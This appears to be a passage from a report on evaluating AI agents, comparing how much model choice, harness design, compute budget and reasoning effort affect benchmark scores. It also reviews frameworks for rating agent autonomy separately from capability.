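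Newer models tend to benefit more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, scores for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the oldest models compared, leveled off early as the budget grew, while most of the later models kept improving. A small fixed budget can therefore understate progress between generations.

Researchers can sometimes tell from run logs how much a limit matters, without running another experiment. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs. In 65 of those, the patch it had written by then still passed. More time could have raised its pass rate by at most 2 percentage points (13 tasks).

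### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort controls how much a model writes before it acts in each call, while the total budget applies to the whole run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because HLE accuracy had peaked at that level in earlier published results. If the peak is real, more reasoning within a call eventually stops helping, though models can still gain from more calls and more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tested only high reasoning settings, so their curves don't show what happens at lower ones.

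The names of effort settings don't form a common scale across developers. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. In Dan and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks at "xhigh" and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% at "high", each in its developer's own harness. Some of the 2.5-point gap could come from differences in effort or harness.

### Cost per solved task

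A larger budget can raise the score and still be a poor purchase. If attempts are independent and someone can tell when one succeeds, the expected cost of a success is

cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

A system that succeeds 5% of the time at $2 per attempt costs $40 per success on average. That could be cheap for a cyberattack, so OpenAI considers cost per success alongside the success rate.

In Luo and colleagues' figures, the best toolset cut the Qwen 8B model's cost per correct localisation from 4.7 cents to 1.2. For the Qwen 32B model, the best toolset raised accuracy by 14 points but also raised the cost per correct localisation from 4.5 cents to 10.9, because the model used far more tokens. These are average costs, and an engineer who can't tell which diagnoses are right wouldn't know when to stop paying for more attempts.

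Spending more doesn't guarantee a better score either. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with one harness and 99.9% for $19,000 with another.

Comparisons of token use have to include failed attempts because they often use the most tokens. In three harnesses that Dan and colleagues compared, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one. When Zhou and colleagues ran Gemma in OpenClaw on HLE questions, its correct answers took fewer tokens on average than correct direct answers. But unsuccessful attempts made up 89.8% of its output, so overall it used 63.9% more tokens per correct answer than direct answering did.

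## Does the model or the harness account for more of the score?

An evaluator can also replace the whole harness around a model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, claim that the harness often affects an agent's score more than the model does. They limit the claim to leading models of similar ability and to long tasks that need many steps of tool use and error recovery. Popular leaderboards compare these models on these tasks, so if the claim is right, differences between harnesses cause many of the small gaps attributed to models.

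### The argument for the harness

Part of the argument comes from control engineering. At each step, the model acts only on what the harness includes in its input, so it can't use a fact the harness has dropped or respond to an error message it never receives. Zhang and colleagues attribute three properties of a run to the harness: stability (whether the run keeps moving towards the goal on average), context drift (how quickly relevant information disappears from the model's input), and control lag (how many steps pass between a fault and the signal that would correct it).

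This explains how a poor harness can ruin a good model's run, but not whether the harnesses people use differ more than the models do. It also understates the model's ability to recover from a confusing result by opening the file again or running another test. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified even with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness. But a small spread is expected among models selected for their high scores, and this comparison covers only one model's change of harness.

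The largest gaps come from Princeton University's HAL. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, they compared a harness built for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for repairing code, and 34% in the general-purpose harness. Zhang and colleagues cite this 34-point gap, and HAL's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* confirms it.

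Each of those scores comes from a single run, and repeated runs can differ. On HAL's leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same setup scored 54% and 68%. Chance could therefore account for part of a 34-point gap, but probably not most of it.

Zhang and colleagues also write that the gaps between harnesses on this test are much larger than the spread between models in either harness. HAL's table contradicts this for SWE-Agent, where scores range from 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning effort to 6% or less for DeepSeek R1, a spread of at least 66 points. One could defend the claim by excluding the weakest models as not comparable, but the result would then depend on the cutoff.

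Some of HAL's low scores look more like technical failures than weak performance. OpenAI's o3 has two entries at the same reasoning effort, one at 46% and one at 0%, and the 0% run cost more ($586 against $483). The model repaired 23 of 50 bugs in one setup, so the 0% probably reflects some incompatibility with the other setup rather than a lack of skill.

No harness is best on every benchmark, either. The specialised harness beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on the 50 coding tasks, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% in the general-purpose harness and 31% in one built for research.

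A harness can also raise a score without making the system more useful. TAU-bench tests customer service tasks, such as changing airline bookings, and its official code includes a harness that shows the model some worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that these examples included actual benchmark tasks. Without the logs, the harness's higher scores would have looked like the result of good design. They excluded the harness, but had already paid for the runs.

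### How to calculate a variance share

Individual score gaps can't settle whether the model or the harness matters more, because anyone can pick a large one. A *variance share* is the fraction of the variation across all the results in a set that is statistically associated with one variable.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each model-harness pair twice. The minimal harness kept the full record in the model's input and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised older steps and gave clearer error messages. The full harness added checks at every step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

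| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from each model's average. This gives model effects of +0.1, +0.9 and −0.9 points. The average of their squares is 0.6.
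2. Do the same for the harnesses. Their effects are −4.9, −0.1 and +5.1 points, and the average square is 16.7.
3. Find what remains in each cell after adding the overall average, the model effect and the harness effect. GLM-5.1 in the full harness should score about 63.2 by that sum but scored 65.5, which leaves 2.3. These remainders are the interaction, and their average square is 1.8.
4. Divide each part by the total, 0.6 + 16.7 + 1.8 = 19.0 after rounding.

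The harness accounts for 88% of the variation in scores, the model for 3% and the interaction between them for 9%. These shares add up to 100% because the design is balanced, with every model tested in every harness.

Zhang and colleagues report a ratio instead of these shares. They calculate how much each model's score varies between harnesses and average the results, which gives a harness variance of 18.5. The average variation between models in the same harness is 2.4, so the ratio is 7.8. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove that both averages include the interaction:

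average harness variance = harness part + interaction part

average model variance = model part + interaction part

The ratio therefore exceeds 1 exactly when the harness part is larger than the model part. But a large interaction pulls the ratio towards 1, which can hide how much the two parts differ. Here the harness part alone is about 30 times the model part.

The ranking of the models also changed between harnesses. With three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, nine reversals were possible, and six occurred. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts, so they are weak evidence that the models suit different harnesses.

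Zhang and colleagues chose the models for their nearly identical coding scores on a leaderboard, from 44.6 to 45.4. They designed the harnesses to differ, and the minimal one lacks features that many working harnesses have. These choices made a low model share likely. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, because the claim covers only comparable models, but the 88% can't be a general estimate of how much harnesses matter.

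Adding one weaker model would reverse the result. If a fourth model had scored 35%, 40% and 45% in the three harnesses, the harnesses would still differ by about 10 points on average, but the model would account for 77% of the variation, the harness for 21% and the interaction for 2%. A variance share depends on which models and harnesses were tested as much as on their effects, so readers also need the effects in points.

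### What public leaderboard entries show

Public leaderboards include more harnesses than most experiments can test. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) audited the entries on SWE-bench's public leaderboards in July 2026. For each entry on the 500-task Verified benchmark, the site publishes a list of the tasks the system solved and a file that should name its model.

Only 61 of the 134 entries had a single usable model tag. Some had a web address instead of a name, and others used different names for the same model, such as "claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet". After cleaning up the names by hand, the researchers identified 30 models and 34 harnesses. The leaderboard contained 55 of the 1,020 possible model-harness pairs.

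Among models that appeared with at least two harnesses, the median difference between the best and worst harness was 15.6 points. Among harnesses that appeared with several models, the median difference between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. The top 30 entries were only 8.8 points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest range, 29.8 points, from 168 solved tasks in its worst harness to 317 in its best.

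These two medians are weaker support for the harness than they appear, because a range usually grows with the number of results in it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses. Unlike in an experiment, teams also chose which model to use and how much work to put into the harness around it.

Liu and colleagues therefore also fitted an equation in which each score is the sum of an overall level, a harness effect and a model effect. They could do this for only 20 pairs, covering ten harnesses and seven models, because the rest had too little overlap. The fitted harness effects span 37.6 points and the model effects span a slightly wider 47.9. The equation reproduces the scores almost perfectly (R² of 0.989), but it has 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores, so a close fit was almost inevitable. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the two ranges are of the same order.

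They also tested whether the gap between two harnesses depends on the model. EPAM AI/Run, for example, solved 95 more tasks than SWE-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4, an interaction of 44 tasks. Of the nine interactions they could test with the available entries, six remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In two cases, with interactions of about 76 and 83 tasks, the order reversed. EPAM AI/Run changed places with both Agentless and AutoCodeRover between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o or another model.

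Those reversals call for some caution because entries that name the same harness and model can also score very differently. EPAM AI/Run's three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. That 116-task range is larger than either interaction. The significance tests account for the choice of tasks, but not for changes a team may have made between submissions. Across the five harness-model pairs with repeat entries, the median difference was 5.4 points, so the typical gap between harnesses is still larger than the typical gap between versions of the same harness.

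### Experiments in which the model mattered more

Several controlled experiments suggest the opposite. Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Mini-SWE-agent gave the model one command-line tool and stopped any command that ran longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode added separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and set no time limit on individual commands.

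| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Across all 5,778 attempts, the task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in success or failure, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% includes both chance and other effects, such as a harness suiting a particular task, which the analysis can't separate from chance because there was only one attempt per combination.

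The choice of model can make a real difference even if it accounts for only 2.65% of the variance, because single attempts vary far more than averages. Suppose two systems attempt the same number of tasks, and one solves 90% while the other solves 80%. Overall they solve 85%, so the variance of a single success or failure is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The variance between the two averages is 0.05² = 0.0025. The choice of system therefore accounts for about 2% of the variance between attempts, even though it changes the success rate by ten points.

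Zhang and colleagues analysed scores averaged over tasks, so their shares don't include a share for the task. Comparing the experiments therefore means leaving the task and the remainder out of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 results too. That leaves 2.65% for the model, 0.29% for the harness and 0.36% for the interaction, or 3.30% in total. The model accounts for about 80% of that total, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

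Most of that 80% comes from Inkling. The other six scores all lie between 95.6% and 97.7%, so without Inkling there is almost no variation to divide between model and harness. Inkling also provides most of the evidence that harnesses matter, since it scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. Only one of the six harness comparisons for the other two models was statistically significant, and that difference was 1.7 points.

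Wang and colleagues used a more varied set of tasks, running five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The tasks covered clinical calculations, searches through long patient histories, work with clinical data, and hospital administration in a web browser. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

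Changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness for all four kinds of task, but the ratio of harness variance to model variance ranged from 0.18 for clinical calculations to 0.64 for searches through patient histories. The ratio also depended on the choice of models. With only three of the five models, it rose to 1.45 for patient-history searches, so the harness affected those scores more than the model did.

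*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest grid, with ten models and seven harnesses. Each pair was run once on 274 office, business and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. The model accounts for 51% of the variation in scores, the harness for 11% and the interaction between them for 38%. Much of the interaction comes from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode but only 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose. Without it, the interaction falls to 17% and the model's share rises to 71%.

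This grid also allows a fairer test of Zhang and colleagues' claim, because it contains a group of similar models. Removing Gemma-4-31B as well leaves the eight models that Yao and colleagues didn't run locally, with averages between 65.8 and 70.7. Among these, the model accounts for 31% of the variation, the harness for 28% and their interaction for 41%. The average harness variance is 4.3 and the average model variance is 4.5, so changing the harness moved scores about as much as changing the model.

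The table below compares the experiments after setting aside differences between tasks and, where the researchers reported them separately, between repeated runs.

| Experiment | Models × harnesses | Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 107 | 71% | 15% | 15% |
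| Yao and colleagues, all models | 10 × 7 | 274 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Yao and colleagues, eight similar models | 8 × 7 | 274 | 31% | 28% | 41% |

The interaction column in the last two rows also includes run-to-run noise, because Yao and colleagues ran each pair only once per task. This matters most for the eight similar models, whose scores vary so little that noise could make up a large part of the 41%.

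Yao and colleagues also tested whether an interaction of this size is useful in practice. They used some of the tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then compared those choices with a single harness for all models on the remaining tasks. Matching harnesses to models changed the average score by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. So someone who already uses a good general harness would gain little partial credit from matching, but would complete slightly more tasks in full.

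### Other reasons why the results differ

The choice of models and harnesses explains much of the disagreement, but several other features of the experiments matter too.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored close to 100% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a better harness could have added at most a few points. Dan and colleagues also report results for the 51 hardest tasks, where there was more room for improvement. Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of them depending on the harness, a range of 22 percentage points, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness, so the lack of room for improvement can't be the only reason its scores were steady.

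A harness feature affects the score only when a task triggers it. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness that let them switch off one feature at a time, and limited each request to about 65,000 tokens. When they switched off the summarising of older steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the browser tasks fell by 39 percentage points, because the record of steps outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by 17 points. The five ordinary harnesses had larger limits and summarised in only 2% to 5% of runs, so the same feature could have almost no effect on their scores.

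Many of the differences between harnesses come from whether the system finishes at all. Wang and colleagues tested harnesses on clinical calculations and patient histories, measuring how often each one produced an answer and how good the answers were on questions that every harness had answered. The share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses, but scores on the shared questions differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. One harness, ZeroClaw, hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the calculations. Such failures matter to users, but they are weak evidence of which harness helps a model reason better.

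Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their logs. In the minimal harness, models often reached a plausible repair but used up their 50 steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke another test. The full harness caught more failed edits and broken tests before submission. A harness has fewer chances to help in this way when a model can finish a task in a few steps.

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models depend less on the harness. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted the same pattern before collecting data but didn't find it. He tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA's easier and middle levels, with three attempts per question. On the middle level, the gap between the best and worst harness was 20 points for Claude Haiku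 4.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the strongest of the three wasn't the least sensitive to the harness.

Opus's gap doubles to 28 points if we leave out runs affected by a software fault, which were mostly in the two more structured harnesses. Half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and level had some missing runs. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace's results have these problems and cover only five models, so they are a reason to doubt the pattern in *Harness-Bench* but not strong evidence against it.

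A developer may also design a model and a harness to work together. Claude Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain in Claude Code is consistent with this, although Claude Code might be a better harness for any model. In *Harness-Bench*, a developer's own harness didn't always give its model the highest score. On the general tasks, OpenAI's Codex wasn't the best harness for any of the three GPT-5.6 models, and GPT-5.6 Luna did best in Claude Code. On a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other media, Codex was best for two of the three.

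The answer can also change when the outcome is token use instead of success. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which was too large for the experiment to miss. The experiment could easily have missed moderate effects on success, because 8 points is only four tasks.

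Other experiments found smaller but substantial differences in cost and token use. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full. For a firm choosing between systems with similar success rates, the harness could matter more than a small difference between models.

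Together, the experiments support a narrower version of Zhang and colleagues' claim. The model accounts for most of the variation in success when the models differ widely in ability, but changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model, or more, when the models are close and the tasks are long. A lead of two or three points between top models is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better unless both ran in the same harness, and even then the order might change in another one.

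### Which score belongs to the model?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, from September 2026, are an extreme case. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Although the model was the same, we can't credit 62.7 points to the model and the other 37.2 to the harness, because the lower score also depended on a harness.

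A single score can't be divided into a model's share and a harness's share. The 62.7% in the standard harness is already a joint result, because that harness also supplies the model's input and carries out its actions. The model needs a harness to play the games, and neither harness would solve them alone. Similarly, a rectangle's area depends on both its width and its height, so nobody can say how many square metres the width contributed. A variance share doesn't solve this problem, because it divides the differences among several results rather than any one score.

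Both scores are correct, and which one is useful depends on the question. To compare Astra with other companies' models, 62.7% is the better figure, because ARC Prize runs them all in the same standard harness. That harness may still suit some models better than others. For example, a model trained to work with a particular way of managing context might do unusually badly without it.

The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's context management, though success in unfamiliar games may not carry over to other work. It is also more relevant to judging what skilled users could get the model to do. An evaluator who tested only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra fails more than a third of the benchmark, but a different harness removed almost all of those failures.

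The two scores don't show whether OpenAI's features would help other models as much, or whether other developers' features would help their own models as much. Answering that would require testing several models in both kinds of harness, as in the grids above. Until someone does, comparing Astra's 99.9% with a competitor's standard-harness score can't establish how far apart the two models are.

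## Can autonomy and deployment conditions be reported separately from capability?

An evaluator can always report a system's permissions and the conditions it ran under separately from its capability, because these are settings. The amount of help a system needs is harder to separate, since a weaker system usually needs more help to finish the same task. Some autonomy scales rate what a system is permitted to do without help, some rate how much help it needs, and some mix the two.

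### Five roles for the user

Scales of machine autonomy long predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own AI agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea machines. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which Feng and colleagues define by the user's role.

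To show that autonomy is a design decision, Feng and colleagues keep an imaginary agent's model, tools and computer the same and change only how it involves the user. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it to help them understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
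|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share, such as reading reports | Edits the plan, does the rest and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the work or requests changes, but can't take over directly |
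| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision on the report's format | Supplies the password, and approves or rejects the format |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report without asking anything | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Developers can lower an agent's autonomy more freely than they can raise it. If they remove every way for the agent to ask for help, it becomes level 5 by design, but that won't make it capable of finishing the report.

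Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as the user if it made the request. A sub-agent that checks every step with a supervising agent would have low autonomy on their scale, even if no person saw any of its work. An evaluator who wants to know about human involvement has to record it separately.

### Adding help until the agent succeeds

To find out how much help an agent needs, Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help. The evaluator chooses a success rate, T, and then follows three steps:

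1. Run the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is level 5.
2. If it falls short, run the tasks again with the helper acting as an approver. If that isn't enough, the helper becomes more involved in each further round, first as a consultant, then as a collaborator and finally as an operator. The helper records every contribution.
3. When the agent reaches T, use these records to assign its level.

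Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 100 software bugs like the login bug and sets T at 80%. The agent repairs 62 alone and 71 with a programmer who only approves actions and supplies passwords. In the third round, the programmer also answers questions, such as whether any account should be able to log in without a password, and the agent repairs 84, which exceeds T and makes it level 3.

The level depends on the threshold T, so the same agent would be level 4 with T at 70% and level 5 with T at 60%. It also depends on capability. If the developer swapped in a stronger model that could repair 85 of the bugs alone, the agent would move from level 3 to level 5 without any change in how it involves the user. The procedure measures how much help the agent needs, which isn't quite the design decision that Feng and colleagues set out to isolate.

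Conversely, an agent that must get approval before each edit would stall in the first round, however capable its model was. A low autonomy level can therefore mean that the agent couldn't solve the tasks alone or that its developer didn't let it try. Evaluators can tell these cases apart if the helper's records separate requests for permission from requests for information.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes this procedure but does not test it. One practical difficulty is the cost, because rating an agent as level 1 takes five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

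Repeated rounds also make a high score by chance more likely. Suppose an agent has a 78% chance of solving each task and gains nothing from help. It has a little over a one-in-three chance of solving at least 80 of 100 tasks in any one round, and about a three-in-four chance of doing so at least once in three rounds. If it does, the evaluator would credit the help with an improvement that came from chance.

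The helper's skill also affects the score. An expert programmer in the operator's role might repair nearly every bug with or without the agent, so the evaluator should also test the helper alone. Publishing the score from each round (62, 71 and 84) would be more informative than only "level 3", because readers could apply their own threshold.

Scores with help also matter for judging risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that fails alone but succeeds if a user gives a simple approval. The risks are similar because the approval is easy to give. A test with no helper would record the second agent as a failure and make it look much safer than it is.

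### Rating autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, rated agents by reading their source code, without running them. They rated the autonomy of ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for AI agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes concern the agent's possible impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the developer has arranged the interactions between agents, whether the agents consult a human, and how easily someone can monitor them.

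Some of this information is easy to find in the code. For example, AutoGen has a human input setting with three values. With "always", the agent asks for input after every step; with "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop; and with "never", it doesn't wait for anyone. But the setting can be misleading, because a developer can combine "always" with an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay.

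Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, the category for agents that never consult the user. But one of them, Dream Team, has a sub-agent that involves a human, while its other sub-agents work alone. GraphRAG has a similar arrangement but received the lowest rating. The ratings may differ because one application uses the human for its main input and the other only as a fallback. A single rating for a system with several agents doesn't show which parts of the work a person sees.

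Three researchers rated the applications. Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if the raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions. The low value for actions may partly reflect how similar the applications were. In the final ratings, eight applications were in the highest group for actions and two were in the middle group. If the individual ratings had the same split, two raters would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time.

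Code inspection takes few resources and doesn't require running a potentially harmful agent. It works well for finding out what a developer allows, but Feng and colleagues object that it can't capture what happens between the agent and the user. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. Counting actual approval requests would help answer this, but the evaluator would have to run the agent to count them.

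### Graded scales and separate permissions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation into a scale from A.0, where the system can do only what a person dictates, to A.5, where it can perform all tasks without oversight. At A.3, it can perform most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. These definitions mix ability with permission, so it is hard to place a system on the scale if it could do every task alone but has to ask before each one.

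Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate three other properties separately: efficacy, the complexity of the agent's goals, and the range of tasks it can handle. Efficacy, the agent's ability to change its surroundings, depends on how much influence it has and the kind of environment it acts in. For example, an agent with limited influence over a physical environment is rated E.3, the same as an agent with intermediate influence that acts only through human intermediaries. One model can therefore have several efficacy ratings, depending on its tools and where it runs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the ratings as initial guidance, and the equal steps between them are a simplification.

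The autonomy scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) combines user input with how much of the agent's code developers write. Its levels rise as both decrease, but the two don't always decrease together. For example, a program in which developers have fixed every step can run for a month without any user input.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each system two ratings. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and designed the scheme for reviewing AI projects there. Levels C1 to C5 describe what a system can do, and levels A1 to A5 describe what the organisation lets it do. Reviewers rate capability first, which sets a maximum for permission, so a C3 system can have at most A3. They then choose a permission level with acceptable risk. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the application.

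Zheng and colleagues apply the scheme to two systems the company uses. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate it C4 because it can break a request to "find and fix data gaps" into steps and coordinate several agents to carry them out. The company runs it at A3, where a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data.

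The other system answers engineers' questions about oil field equipment. It is C3 but runs at A2, so it gives advice and people carry out any action. The company allows it less autonomy because nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and a mistake with equipment deep in a well may be impossible to undo.

A single rating for the drilling-data system would omit either its level 4 capability or the fact that it operates at level 3, with a person still approving its important actions. With both ratings, the company can change the system's permissions without reassessing its capability. But reviewers assign the levels by judgement, and Zheng and colleagues report neither test scores nor how often people stepped in. They leave the question of how much reviewers' ratings differ to future work.

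The cap on permission also conflicts with Feng and colleagues' view that even an unsupervised calculator agent is highly autonomous. Zheng and colleagues rate a system that only returns results when called as C1, which limits it to A1, where a person must start each task. The cap makes sense for complex work with serious consequences, but it is too strict for simple jobs where errors do little harm.

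### Does autonomy rise with capability?

Morris and colleagues tie autonomy more closely to capability. According to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues suggest that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities progress. Their levels describe the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. The names can be confusing because the AI is the consultant at their level 2, while the user is the consultant at Feng and colleagues' level 3.

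The two positions are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy is practical and developers choose a level within that limit. Both ExxonMobil systems fit this description because they operate one level below the maximum. The disagreement matters more for interpreting data from real use. People tend to give more capable systems more autonomy, so the two will rise together in that data even though a developer could have set them separately.

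People may also leave agents unsupervised mainly on easy tasks. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, with or without supervision. If easy tasks make up 80% of its unsupervised work and 20% of its supervised work, it will solve 82% of its unsupervised tasks and 58% of its supervised ones. Grouping these results by autonomy level would make supervision look harmful even though it had no effect.

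Some researchers use task length to measure autonomy. Longer tasks usually contain more steps, so an agent working without help must keep going for longer and recover from more mistakes. METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose using the time humans take as a proxy for the complexity of an agent's goals, which they rate separately from its autonomy.

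Task length doesn't measure how much human involvement an agent has in use. A developer can have an agent ask for approval ten times during a one-hour task, or not at all. A time horizon of ten hours also means that the model fails half of all ten-hour tasks, and few people would leave such work unsupervised if failure had serious consequences. The time horizon measures capability in tests without help, and gives some idea of how much autonomy might be practical.

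### Results grouped by human involvement

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Counting all of these tasks as successes would be accurate for supervised agents but would overstate what agents can do alone. For example, if agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks and people intervened in 55% of the successes, the agents would have completed only 27% of the tasks without help (0.60 × 0.45). That figure would be a minimum, because the agents might have completed some of the others alone if nobody had stepped in.

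An intervention could be a single correction or hours of guidance. Lassiter and Bent give two measures that together help to distinguish these:

intervention rate = tasks with an intervention ÷ all tasks

interventions per step = total interventions ÷ total steps.

Suppose two agents each complete 100 tasks of 200 steps, and people intervene in 60 of each agent's tasks. Both agents then have interventions in 60% of tasks. But if people intervene once per affected task for one agent and 30 times for the other, the agents have 3 and 90 interventions per 1,000 steps. Someone deciding how many supervisors to hire would need the number of interventions per 1,000 steps.

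Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* groups the company's research and development work by how much AI contributes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the grouping uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

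By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the 26%, so at least 64% was at AL3. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the two figures as the share that Claude drives and the share on which it collaborates with staff, which makes them sound like separate categories.

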